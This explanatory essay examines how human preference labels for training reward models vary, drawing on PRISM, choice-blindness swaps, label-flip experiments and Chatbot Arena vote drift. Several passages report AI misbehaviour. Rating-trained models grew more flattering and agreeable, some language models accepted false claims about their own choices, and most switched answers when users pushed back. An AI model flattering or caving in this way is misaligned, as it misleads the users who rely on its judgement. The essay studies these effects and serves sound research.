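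The link also held when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations. People's relative priorities among the seven attributes added no detectable information about length, but their absolute importance ratings did, mainly because people who cared more about fit with their own values gave length less weight. Chen and colleagues hadn't expected that result, so it needs confirmation in other data.

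Requests had no detectable association with the length weight of the same conversation, although people wrote them soon after giving their ratings. This may be because people continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. Someone who picks a long answer and then has to read several more from the same model has more reason to complain about length. That would hide the usual pattern, in which people who ask for short answers reward length less.

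An independent coder who read a sample of the feedback also found that the search rules had detected only about a fifth of the real requests about length, and that about a quarter of what they detected was not a request about length. Better detection could make the link stronger or weaker.

### Predicting a person's next choice

The researchers next tested whether knowing something about a person helps to predict which of two answers they will rate higher. A pooled model, which uses the same weights for everybody, was right for 65.8% of pairs. They then added different kinds of personal information:

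| Change to the pooled model | Change in accuracy, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Add remarks about length, formatting and refusals from other conversations | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Add the person's past liking for particular models | +0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| Add the person's written wishes for an AI | +0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| Add stated priorities, linked to models' reputations | +0.02 | −0.11 to 0.17 |
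| Add stated priorities, linked to text features | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| Use a more flexible pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

A gain of 0.13 percentage points means one more correct prediction in about 770 pairs, while the better pooled model gets one more right in about 90. Adding information can lower accuracy because the model also learns chance patterns that don't recur.

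A pooled model that averaged Ben's and Carla's weights would use +2.5 per doubling of length and get all three of Carla's pairs wrong, but people like Carla seem to be uncommon. Chen and colleagues estimated that people's weights on length average 0.23 with a standard deviation of 0.17, in units adjusted for how widely each person spreads their ratings. If the weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven marks longer answers down. The rest differ mainly in how much they reward length, and someone who adds 3 points for a longer answer ranks it first just as someone who adds 10 does. This is consistent with the finding that person-specific weights made the predicted ratings slightly more accurate but did not improve the predicted order.

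Individual weights were also hard to estimate. When the researchers divided each person's conversations into two random halves and estimated the weights from each, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. Simulations showed that such low correlations are normal with so few conversations, even if people's weights differ.

More data per person may not be enough, however. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) fitted reward models with a shared part and a personal part to PRISM and to another data set, Community Alignment. From Community Alignment they used 200 people with a median of 225 comparisons each. The personal part brought no reliable gain on either data set. The method did find individual preferences that they had planted in artificial data, so it can detect strong differences. Real differences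 may be weaker or take a form that the method can't represent.

People's reactions to personalised models are consistent with these results. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited 530 of the PRISM participants back after two years to talk to four versions of a Llama model without knowing which was which. After one answer from each, participants preferred the version trained on their own earlier ratings in 31.8% of trials, the version trained on everyone's ratings in 28.5%, the unmodified model in 22.0%, and a version whose prompt described the participant in 17.7%. The version with the descriptive prompt also wrote the shortest answers, which explains much of its poor result, since each additional 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of being chosen by 1.57. After full conversations, how often participants ranked each of the two trained versions first did not differ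 significantly.

### Self-knowledge, wording, measurement and noise

The PRISM results show that people have some insight into what they reward, because their stated priorities predicted which models they favoured. Their reasons for individual choices also matched their own impressions. For example, people who said they had chosen an answer for its creativity usually also rated it as creative. But they gave both ratings at the same time and in nearly the same words, so the match may partly reflect a wish to be consistent. Reported and estimated weights also agreed well in the study by Morris and colleagues, where people chose between homes with listed attributes. The poor match with PRISM's text features therefore seems due in large part to how Chen and colleagues measured the attributes.

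In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) also found that how criteria are measured affects how well they predict human verdicts. They studied verdicts on 2.8 million texts, including jokes, news articles and mathematical proofs. In every field, criteria that a language model judged from a written description predicted the verdicts better than features a program could check. A model trained directly on the texts and verdicts did better still, so people also share preferences that the written criteria don't capture. These verdicts come from editors, reviewers and crowds, so the study doesn't show how well individuals know their own preferences.

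An experiment with lotteries largely avoids the measurement problem, because the payments and probabilities are on the screen. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI that would choose for them. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly predicted 74% of their later choices from their earlier ones and 71% from their instructions. Two earlier choices were as useful as the instructions. When an AI wrote the instructions in the same setting, they worked about as well as the full set of choices, so the useful information could be put into words, but people apparently had trouble doing so. They were also no better than chance at picking whether their choices or their instructions worked better for them.

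The words in the PRISM survey may also have been too abstract. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Two people who set a slider to the same position might then reward different answers, even if both know exactly what they want. We can't tell from PRISM how much this matters, because the requests about length were not only more specific than the sliders but also concerned a different subject, and people made them after seeing answers. A slider for "It is important that responses are short" might have predicted the weight on length just as well. To find out, researchers would have to ask about the same feature in both general and specific terms before people see any answers.

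Noise in the ratings is certainly part of why individual choices are hard to predict. When participants in the follow-up both rated and ranked the same four conversations, the two methods gave the same favourite in only 68.8% of trials. Their general wishes seemed more stable, as 92% agreed that what they had written two years earlier still reflected their preferences, although they could see the old text when they answered. But noise can't easily explain why priorities predicted the weight on a model's reputation and not the weight on text features, because both results come from the same ratings. The difference must lie in what the researchers compared the ratings with.

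### Asking about an answer the person has read

A user who says that helpfulness and accuracy matter most tells a developer little about how long answers should be. A remark such as "this could have been half as long" is more informative, and the PRISM data suggest that it is also related to the person's later ratings. An assistant could therefore show a draft and ask what to change, or ask directly about length and formatting. Such remarks would still need checking against later choices, because they show whether a person wants shorter or longer answers but not by how much, and the ideal length depends on the topic.

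If someone asks for short answers and then rates longer ones higher, the ratings alone can't show whether the developer should follow the request or the ratings. People also reward things they might not want on reflection. In the follow-up, Kirk and colleagues had a language model score the conversations for flattery and excessive agreement. The versions trained on ratings showed more of both, and people rated conversations higher when they were more flattering, even after the researchers adjusted for length. If a developer always lets the ratings override what people say, an assistant may learn to flatter users who have asked it for honest criticism.

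## Swapped choices and reworded questions: how a label depends on the asking

PRISM participants sometimes rated one conversation highest but ranked another first. Carelessness may explain much of this, but psychologists have known since the early 1970s that changing how a question is asked can also shift people's answers in a predictable direction, which carelessness alone wouldn't do. Such shifts are hard to reconcile with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes stable rewards that don't depend on the form of the question.

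### The bet people choose and the bet they price higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered students pairs of bets with almost the same average payoff. The students played for points that converted into money. One pair looked like this:

| | If they win | If they lose | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 400 points (35 chances in 36) | −100 points (1 in 36) | 386 points |
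| Long shot | 1,600 points (11 in 36) | −150 points (25 in 36) | 385 points |

Lichtenstein and Slovic describe a student who chose a safe bet over a long shot all three times he saw the pair. When asked three times for the lowest price at which he would sell each bet, he named 400 points for the safe bet every time, and 500, 650 and 550 for the long shot. A reward model trained on his choices would score the safe bet higher, but one trained on his prices would score the long shot higher.

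Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the reversal to how people arrive at each answer. To set a price, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it down, usually not far enough. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the odds count for more. In a larger experiment with imaginary stakes, 127 of 173 students reversed every time, pricing the long shot higher whenever they had chosen the safe bet. They weren't indifferent between the bets, because they reported preferences just as strong for the choices they later reversed as for the ones they didn't.

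Two economists, Grether and Plott, set out to discredit these results with better incentives and controls, and found the reversals again. Slovic reviews this work and similar results outside gambling in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). In one study, 41% of people chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer. Slovic concludes that people giving such answers are often constructing a preference, not reporting one they already had.

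Slovic limits this claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. The reversals also disappeared in experimental markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, got feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency. Labellers get plenty of repetition, but usually nothing happens to them if two of their answers conflict.

### Fifty labellers and a switched answer

Experiments on choice blindness test for a more drastic failure by secretly replacing what a person chose and checking whether the person notices. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* recounts the first such experiment, in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and a card trick left them holding the other photograph. They missed 87% of the swaps at the time and still hadn't detected 70% after the experiment.

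In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried this on labelling for reward models. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from HH-RLHF, a public collection of comparisons from Anthropic. After half of their choices, they had to justify the choice in writing on a new page. The page showed a single answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." In four of these ten cases, it was the answer they had rejected. The page had no A or B label and didn't show the other answer, so people could detect a swap only from memory.

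Across the 200 swaps, participants objected to 18, or 9%. The other 91% passed without an objection, and 39 of the 50 people never objected at all. Wu sorted the justifications for the 182 unreported swaps into three kinds:

| Kind of justification | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted: it fits the answer on the page | 42 | Praise for a list of steps that only the swapped-in answer contained |
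| Recall: it fits the answer the person had really chosen | 69 | Praise for details about Columbus that only the chosen answer contained |
| Generic: it could fit either | 71 | "Good response. I like it" |

One person had chosen an answer that explained how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The page instead showed the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, and the person praised it as specific and accurate. Such cases made up 21% of all swaps. More often, people defended the answer they had really chosen, perhaps because they remembered it and didn't read the page again. The exact numbers are uncertain because language models did most of the sorting, and a second round of checks reclassified 13 cases.

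People may also notice a swap and keep quiet. Nine of the participants who never objected described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) looked for physical signs of noticing by testing 64 people with photographs or faces and measuring their pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Pupils widened after swaps whether or not people reported them, and participants often failed to report swaps they had noticed. They might have thought, for example, that they had pressed the wrong key or that the computer had made a mistake. Grassi and colleagues call this evidence conclusive. That seems too strong for the swaps people never reported, even afterwards, because only 11 people in the first experiment provided data on them.

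### What an unnoticed swap says about the first click

The 91% is not an error rate for preference labels, because Wu's participants had already made their choice when the misleading page appeared. Wu argues that the developer gets a corrupted label whether labellers miss a swap or merely don't mention it, but ordinary labelling software records the first click, and nobody swaps the answers afterwards. Wu acknowledges that ordinary labelling collects only the choice, and that professional platforms often keep both answers on the screen.

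An unnoticed swap doesn't show that the first choice was arbitrary. People have to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they picked to notice a swap, but they can choose consistently without remembering, as long as they judge the texts the same way when they see both again. A labeller could therefore miss every swap and still make the same choice ten times out of ten. Noticing every swap doesn't show that the choices were considered either, since a labeller who chose by tossing a coin could remember what they clicked on.

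A direct test would be to have people compare the same pairs again some weeks later, which Wu leaves to future work. Participants agreed with the original HH-RLHF labels on only 56.1% of pairs, where random clicking would give about 50%. But other people gave those labels, so the disagreement could reflect differences in taste between people as well as unstable preferences.

The swaps matter more for systems that remind people of their earlier answers. Suppose Anna's assistant tells her, "You said that letters from friends go at the top", when she had said the opposite. The assistant shouldn't count her silence as confirmation. The false reminder may even change what she wants. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, describe earlier experiments in which people came to like the swapped-in option more within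 seconds. Wu cites another experiment in which secretly reversing people's answers about politics shifted how they intended to vote.

Replacing people with language models doesn't remove the problem. Wu had fifteen models choose between answers and then told them, falsely, that they had chosen the other one. Nine of them accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, but they could reread their original choice and reasons in the conversation. When the first reply contained only the choice, four models became significantly easier to fool, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Wu presents this jump as a general result in the abstract, although six models still detected nearly all of the false statements. Open disagreement had a much stronger effect. When the user correctly recalled the model's choice but called the other answer much better and asked the model to reconsider, the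 median model switched in 91.4% of cases.

### What flipped labels do to a reward model

To measure how much harm wrong labels do, Wu flipped the labels on a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training comparisons in HH-RLHF. Wu then trained two reward models on the altered data, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), and tested them on 8,552 other comparisons with their original labels.

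Developers usually check a reward model's pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher reward. Wu also measured the reward margin, which is how much higher the preferred answer's reward is on average. According to fitted curves, the margin halved when 16.3% of the labels were flipped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Accuracy hardly changed at first. DeBERTa's fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. With 50% flipped, it fell by 17.4 points, to the level of guessing.

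The Bradley-Terry model explains how the margin can collapse while accuracy holds. Suppose 95 out of 100 labellers prefer answer A to answer B. If 10% of the labels are flipped at random, A loses about 9.5 of its votes and gains 0.5 from B, which leaves 86:

| Labels flipped | Votes for A | Fitted reward gap | Answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95 | 2.9 | A |
| 10% | 86 | 1.8 | A |
| 30% | 68 | 0.8 | A |
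| 50% | 50 | 0 | Neither |

The gap starts shrinking with the first wrong labels and has halved when about 15% are wrong, but A stays ahead until half the labels are wrong. Accuracy depends only on which answer is ahead, so it doesn't change as the gap shrinks.

Accuracy can also hide changes that cancel out. When trained with 10% of the labels flipped, DeBERTa ranked about 11% of the test pairs differently than when trained on the original labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so roughly 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. The flipped labels may not have caused all of these changes, because two models trained on identical labels from different random starting points would also disagree on some pairs.

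A smaller margin can be harmless in best-of-N sampling, since halving every reward leaves the order unchanged and the same answer wins. It matters more in reinforcement learning, where developers often combine the reward with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If the penalty stays the same, a smaller reward has less influence.

Wu tested best-of-N sampling with 64 answers to each of 200 requests, using a reward model trained on the original labels as the judge. Picking the highest-scoring answer raised the judge's score by 0.335 when the labels were clean, but the gain fell to about zero as the share of flipped labels rose to 50%. Some loss was inevitable, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information. The 0.335 figure also overstates the gain, because the judge learned from the same labels as the model it was judging.

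Even when the reward model was trained on 50% flipped labels, the top score rose as it scored more answers. Wu calls this an illusion of optimisation. It happens with any set of varied scores, because the highest of 64 random numbers tends to be higher than the highest of eight, so a rising reward is no evidence that the answers are getting better. The models also relied more on length as the labels got worse, with the correlation between an answer's length and its reward rising from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped.

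Label errors did the most damage on close pairs. Wu flipped the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the largest margins or the 30% with the smallest. Flipping the clearest pairs left the average margin largely intact, while flipping the closest pairs nearly eliminated it in both models. After the flips on close pairs, DeBERTa ranked 40% of the test pairs differently from the model trained without flips, compared with 23% after the flips on clear pairs.

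Wu finds this worrying because close calls are also where choices are easiest to swap unnoticed. Wu's second experiment found this with language models, and Grassi and colleagues found something similar with people and photographs. But in this test Wu flipped the labels on all the close pairs, which trains the reward model to make a consistent mistake. A labeller who can't decide will get only about half of them wrong, and those errors largely cancel out. The result is better evidence of what happens when labellers share a bias on close pairs, such as always picking the longer answer when both seem equally good.

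Wu gives UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of ratings, as an example of a real data set with large errors. It had a scoring bug, and correcting the affected ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the data set's release.

### Rewording the question to suit the algorithm

If people's answers depend on the question, developers can try to ask in a way that suits the algorithm. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this in their delivery game, where each move subtracts one point, each coin adds one and reaching the destination adds 50. Suppose a vehicle makes three moves on each of two paths. On path X, it drives away from the destination and collects two coins, scoring −1. On path Y, it drives straight towards the destination, scoring −3.

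X has more points so far, but Y is the better decision because X gains two coins and leaves the vehicle six moves further from the destination. If a labeller picks Y for that reason and the algorithm treats the choice as a judgement of points so far, it will learn that coins are bad. So either the algorithm has to be designed for the standard people use, or people have to use the standard it was designed for.

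The scores they displayed on the screen aren't practical outside an experiment, because calculating them requires the reward that the developer is trying to learn. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore tried two other interventions. In one, they taught people to calculate either a path's points or its shortfall from the best possible play, and had them practise with feedback. In the other, they changed only the question:

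| Intended standard | Question |
|---|---|
| None in particular | "Which path do you prefer?" |
| Points so far | "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" |
| Quality of decisions | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" |

The effects varied with the setting:

| Intervention | Shift towards points so far | Shift towards quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Training, then questions about the same game | Significant | Significant |
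| Training, then questions about a new game | Significant | None |
| New wording only | Small but significant | Small, not significant |

The researchers suspect that calculating the quality of decisions and then learning a second game tired people. Participants who did this reported more trouble concentrating than those who learned to count points. People's choices also fitted the decision standard fairly well without any training, which left less room for improvement.

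In another version of the game, tunnels took the vehicle to random places. Asking about better decision-making again had no significant effect. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to shift people towards a standard that gives a path credit for lucky outcomes. It didn't do so significantly, but it did significantly shift them towards judging the quality of decisions. A designer evidently can't predict the effect of a wording just by reading it.

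These experiments had only nine or ten people per group. The statistical tests treated each person's comparisons, about 50 in all, as independent, although answers from one person tend to be alike, so the small effect of wording (p < 0.05) is less certain than it looks. Still, the algorithm usually learned rewards that led to better driving when people had received an intervention that matched its assumption. The main exception was training people to count points in the same game, which made the learned rewards worse.

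### Better measurement or a manufactured answer

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. That is a reasonable description of the delivery game. Participants had learned its scoring rules, and under those rules X can have more points so far while Y is the better decision. Someone who picks X when asked about points and Y when asked about decisions hasn't contradicted themselves. "Which path do you prefer?" is vaguer, so each labeller has to choose a standard.

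The researchers suggest collecting both kinds of answer because they contain different information. In their lottery example, winning is better than losing, but buying the ticket was a bad decision even if it won. A reward model trained on answers to only one of the two questions would miss one of these facts.

Outside a game, there may be no scoring rules to consult. Suppose labellers compare a blunt reply and an encouraging reply to someone with a poor business idea. Most might choose one reply when asked "Which reply would this person rather read?" and the other when asked "Which reply would serve this person better?" Both questions are sensible, but a developer who uses only one has largely decided the result before labelling begins. Labellers who have never thought about how honest such a reply should be may also take their answer from the question's wording.

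Surveys that ask people to put a value on nature have the same problem. Slovic describes a proposal that their designers should work as architects, who help people build a value they can defend, and "not as archaeologists", who uncover what is already there. If every wording has some influence, avoiding influence can't be the goal. A developer could instead ask some labellers both questions, show them where their answers conflict and let them decide which answer should count, though this would take longer than a click.

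Labellers can also adjust their answers on purpose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement because they knew their answers would train an AI system. Such answers express how people want the system to behave rather than what they like, though they may still be what the developer needs.

### When an unstable answer is still a preference

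Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether labels express preferences at all before working out how to combine them. They distinguish four kinds of label. Non-attitudes, a term from survey research, come from people who answer without having any opinion. Constructed preferences are formed on the spot. Measurement artefacts occur when, for example, someone misreads the task. Genuine preferences tend to stay the same over time and under different wordings.

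Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM in which someone's ratings of identical content differed by at least 15 points. In the clearest example, one participant saw the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. All 44 were selected for being inconsistent, so these figures don't show that most PRISM ratings are non-attitudes. The classification also depends on the content, because the researchers assume there is nothing in a routine greeting to have a preference about.

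Another possible explanation for the greeting's ratings is that participants scored it relative to the other models' answers shown alongside it. It could deserve a high score next to three bad answers and a low one next to three good ones. If people used the slider this way, their comparisons on each screen could be perfectly stable, and a reward model trained on those comparisons would be unaffected.

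That explanation doesn't apply to PluriHarms, a data set in which 100 people rated how harmful requests are. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded request for essentially the same thing. Across pairs that the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points, while 70.8% differed by no more than 15.

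The less consistent people also gave lower harm ratings, by 13 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency as well as adding noise. But someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If that explains part of the pattern, removing inconsistent labellers would favour people who call everything harmful. The researchers leave open whether this filtering would produce a better reward model.

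They concede that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts can have a real but weak preference, and that training on it, as the usual approach does, can be reasonable. The Bradley-Terry model would represent this preference as a reward gap of 1.1. The choice may vary because legitimate considerations matter more on some occasions than on others. For example, Anna might usually want her friend's letter at the top, but not on a day when she has three deadlines.

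The concession doesn't apply if the person has no preference, or if their choices follow something irrelevant, such as the order of the answers. Suppose a labeller compares A and B eight times over several weeks and picks A six times. If A was on the left those six times and on the right the other two, the labeller may just be clicking on the left. Someone with no opinion who clicks at random also has a 14% chance of picking A at least six times. Putting A on each side equally often would expose a habit of clicking on the left, but ruling out random clicking takes more repetitions.

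Ghafouri and colleagues accept that testing every label would cost too much and suggest repeating a small subset of questions. Some of the repeats should use different wording, because a labeller who reacts to a particular phrase may give the same answer every time they see it. Even reworded repeats wouldn't reveal that two labellers understand "helpful" differently, since each could apply their own meaning consistently, so a developer would have to ask them what they mean by it.

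## Verdicts on unchanged models over time: Chatbot Arena

Repeating a question after a few weeks shows whether a labeller is consistent, but developers may collect reward data over years. In that time, AI systems improve and people get used to better answers, so an answer that seemed impressive in 2023 may seem poor a year later. The label "acceptable" would then mean something different in each year's data, even if every labeller had answered carefully.

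The same uncertainty applies when users complain that a chatbot has become worse. Sometimes a company has changed the model behind the name, but the users may also have changed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), who had also analysed the PRISM ratings, looked for changes in users in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. They used votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare language models.

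### Votes on models that stay the same

A visitor to Arena writes a prompt and sees answers from two anonymous models that the site has picked. The visitor can vote for either answer, call it a tie or click "both are bad", and learns the models' names only afterwards.

LMSYS, the research organisation that ran the site, published a log of about 1.8 million votes. From these, Chen and colleagues took the 1,260,967 votes between May 2023 and August 2024 in which both models were "frozen". Frozen models include dated versions that a company publishes as fixed, such as gpt-4-0314, and models whose weights anyone can download, such as Llama 2. The researchers excluded names like gemini-pro, which can refer to different models from month to month.

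This left 106 models in 2,231 pairs. The main analysis compares votes on each pair only with votes on the same pair at other times, so the arrival of stronger models on the site can't affect the result directly. But half of the votes were on pairs that stayed on the site for about two months or less, and 92% of the votes date from 2024. The trend over the whole period therefore combines evidence from many overlapping pairs.

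### A threshold for acceptable answers

Chen and colleagues describe a vote with a simple model. The voter sees a quality qA in one answer and qB in the other, and has a threshold r that an answer must reach to be acceptable:

"Both are bad" if the higher of qA and qB is below r

Otherwise, the voter picks the better answer. Suppose someone scores answers from 0 to 10 and compares models A and B on seven requests, first with a threshold of 4 and later with a threshold of 6:

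| Request | Quality of A | Quality of B | Vote with threshold 4 | Vote with threshold 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | A | A |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | A | A |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | B | B |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | A | Both bad |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | A | Both bad |
| 6 | 2 | 5 | B | Both bad |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | Both bad | Both bad |

The number of "both are bad" votes rises from one to four, although the voter never changes their mind about which answer is better. Model A wins four of six decisive votes at first and two of three later, or 67% both times.

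But A's share can change. If A had also given the better answer to request 6, its share would have fallen from five in six (83%) to two in three (67%). A higher threshold never reverses the order of two answers, but it can remove comparisons that mostly favoured one model. We can only tell from the data whether this happened on Arena.

A voter who reads more closely and notices more faults will also reject more answers, because the perceived quality falls while the threshold stays the same. We can't tell this apart from a higher threshold using the votes, and Chen and colleagues describe both changes as becoming "pickier".

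### Harsher verdicts in the same order

On average, 17.1% of votes were "both are bad". For the same pair of models, this share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, almost entirely at the expense of decisive votes:

| Share of votes | Change per month, whole period | Change per month, 2024 only |
|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | +1.71 points | +1.91 points |
| One answer wins | −1.62 points | −1.96 points |
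| Tie | −0.09 points (not significant) | +0.05 points (not significant) |
| Decisive votes that the stronger model wins | +0.13 points (not significant) | 0.00 points (not significant) |

Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes both in May to October 2023 and in February to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The later votes came 5.3 months after the earlier ones on average, so the share rose by about 1.5 percentage points a month.

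The direction of the trend is more certain than its speed. At 1.71 points a month, the share would have risen by about 26 points in 15 months. But when the researchers estimated each month separately, the share was 17.8 points higher in August 2024 than in May 2023, a rise of about 1.2 points a month. Pairs that people judged over at least six months showed a similar rise of 1.10 points a month.

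The stronger model of a pair won about two thirds of the decisive votes. In 2024, the 95% interval for the total change in this share ran from −1.9 to +1.9 points, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. In 2023, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the early months, then stayed 4 to 6 points below its starting level. There were few votes and few models at that stage, so the fall may mean little, but the evidence that comparisons held steady comes from 2024. A flat average could also hide changes in individual pairs that cancel out.

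Meanwhile, the models on the site improved so much that one from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, because voters' harsher verdicts roughly cancelled out the improvement.

### Prompts, settings and the website

If people ask harder questions over time, they might reject more answers even from unchanged models. The log records features such as the language, the length, whether the prompt involves code, and seven difficulty tags that a language model assigned, but not the prompts or answers themselves. Adjusting for the prompt and the conversation lowered the trend from 1.71 to 1.57 points a month. The trend was 1.30 points a month for easy English prompts with a single reply.

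These features explain only about 2% of the variation in votes on the same pair, so they may miss much of what makes a prompt hard. Chen and colleagues calculate that unrecorded features would need to have far more influence than the recorded ones to explain the whole trend, but this assumes that both kinds relate to the trend in a similar way. A direct test would compare votes on identical prompts at different times. The closest available check, which used prompts marked in the log as recurring often, gave a trend of 1.61 but had too few votes for the result to be significant.

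A company can also run a fixed model with new settings, such as a different limit on length. The researchers therefore checked whether each model's answers had changed in length. Length was stable for only eight of the 40 models they checked, although it can also change because people make different requests. Among pairs of these eight models, "both are bad" verdicts still rose by 1.16 points a month.

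To allow for redesigns of the voting page, the researchers measured the trend only within the periods between changes. It was still positive, at 1.03 to 2.61 points a month depending on how many changes they counted. On 7 August 2024, a week before the log ends, the share of "both are bad" votes jumped by 8.7 points while daily traffic grew by about 30%. The jump is unexplained, but voters' standards are unlikely to have risen that much overnight. Without the last week, the overall trend is 1.56 points a month.

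### Whether the same people became harsher

The voters might have changed instead, for example if enthusiasts voted first and sceptics joined later. To follow individual voters, Chen and colleagues used a scrambled version of each vote's network address. Among the 24,508 addresses with votes at least a month apart, the share of "both are bad" votes from the same address rose by 1.90 percentage points a month. The rise was 2.30 points a month for votes from the same address on the same pair, though only 1,292 addresses had such votes.

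An address identifies a device or a network, so everyone in an office or a student residence may appear as one voter. If a voter's sceptical colleagues start using the site, the votes from their shared address become harsher even though no one's standards have changed. One person can also appear under several addresses. The result makes it less likely that a change in who votes explains the whole trend, but tracking known individuals would be stronger evidence.

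People who joined later were also harsher from the start. For the same pair, an address's first recorded vote was 1.25 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later that the address first appeared. These people may have raised their standards by using other chatbots, or they may have been more critical to begin with.

Chen and colleagues favour a psychological explanation, adaptation-level theory, which holds that people judge things against a reference point formed by past experience. As AI improves, the reference point rises and an unchanged model seems worse. A strong model in someone's previous vote did not make their next verdict harsher, so any such effect must build up slowly. However, the average quality of Arena's models rose almost in a straight line over time, so it is impossible to separate its influence from that of anything else that grew in those months.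 The researchers propose an experiment in which people use stronger or weaker AI and then rate the same saved answers.

### Stable rankings and unstable choices

Researchers who study synthetic speech met a similar problem earlier, because their listeners usually rate recordings from 1 to 5. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (2023) shows that some systems get lower scores when a test includes only good systems.

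Cooper and Yamagishi (2021), in *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, played recordings from contests held between 2008 and 2020 to 304 new listeners. Within each contest, the systems' new average scores correlated at 0.91 or higher with the old ones, but the scores typically differed by 0.2 to 0.8 points. These differences can't all be attributed to time, since the new listeners were native speakers of Japanese and heard systems from many contests together. The results suggest that scores given in the same session can preserve an order, even if the numbers mean little outside that session.

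Direct comparisons may also produce more agreement between people. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged paintings on several qualities and agreed more when comparing two paintings than when scoring one at a time.

But an individual's comparisons can change over time. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Over three to five sessions within about two weeks, participants changed their answers to repeated questions 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when each patient had several advantages. For the least stable group, models trained on one session became significantly worse at predicting later choices in three of four tests.

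This is compatible with the flat trend on Arena, because changes in opposite directions cancel out when many people vote. Comparisons from different periods are therefore safer to combine in a reward model for everyone than in one for a single person. For a personal model, the developer also has to decide which choices to follow. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants relied on fewer factors as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. Giving recent choices more weight makes sense only if they had worked out what mattered.

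### A system tuned to the first round of ratings

Raters may also become more lenient, as researchers seemed to when Zhang and colleagues had them rate the same idea twice. Their test of an AI system tuned to the first round shows that results can depend heavily on the correction for such a shift.

The system generated 100 research ideas for each participant, and a language model scored them on eight qualities. In the first round, participants rated the six ideas that scored highest under weights the researchers had chosen. The researchers then adjusted the scoring to match those ratings and used it to choose six ideas from the same 100 for the second round.

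People rated the second set 0.29 points higher than the first. After correcting for how much each person's rating of the repeated idea changed, the second set was 0.16 points lower, with a 95% interval from −0.77 to +0.45. On average, nearly three of the six ideas were the same in both rounds, which diluted any real improvement. Without these ideas, the gain was 0.57 points before the correction and 0.12 after it, which was not significant.

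The correction depends on a single repeated idea per person. In a side experiment, 24 other researchers rated all seven ideas twice, and their ratings rose by 0.13 points, which was also not significant. Subtracting 0.13 instead of the repeated idea's 0.44 would leave about half of the original 0.29-point gain. A correction therefore needs many judgements of the reference items, or it can add more error than it removes.

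### What drift does to reward data

If a developer trained a reward model on pass-or-fail labels from Arena's first and last months, the labels would make the 2024 models look no better than those of 2023, because people rejected both answers in a comparison about as often in each period. Similar answers would also be labelled acceptable in one period and unacceptable in the other, with nothing in the training data to indicate that the standard had changed.

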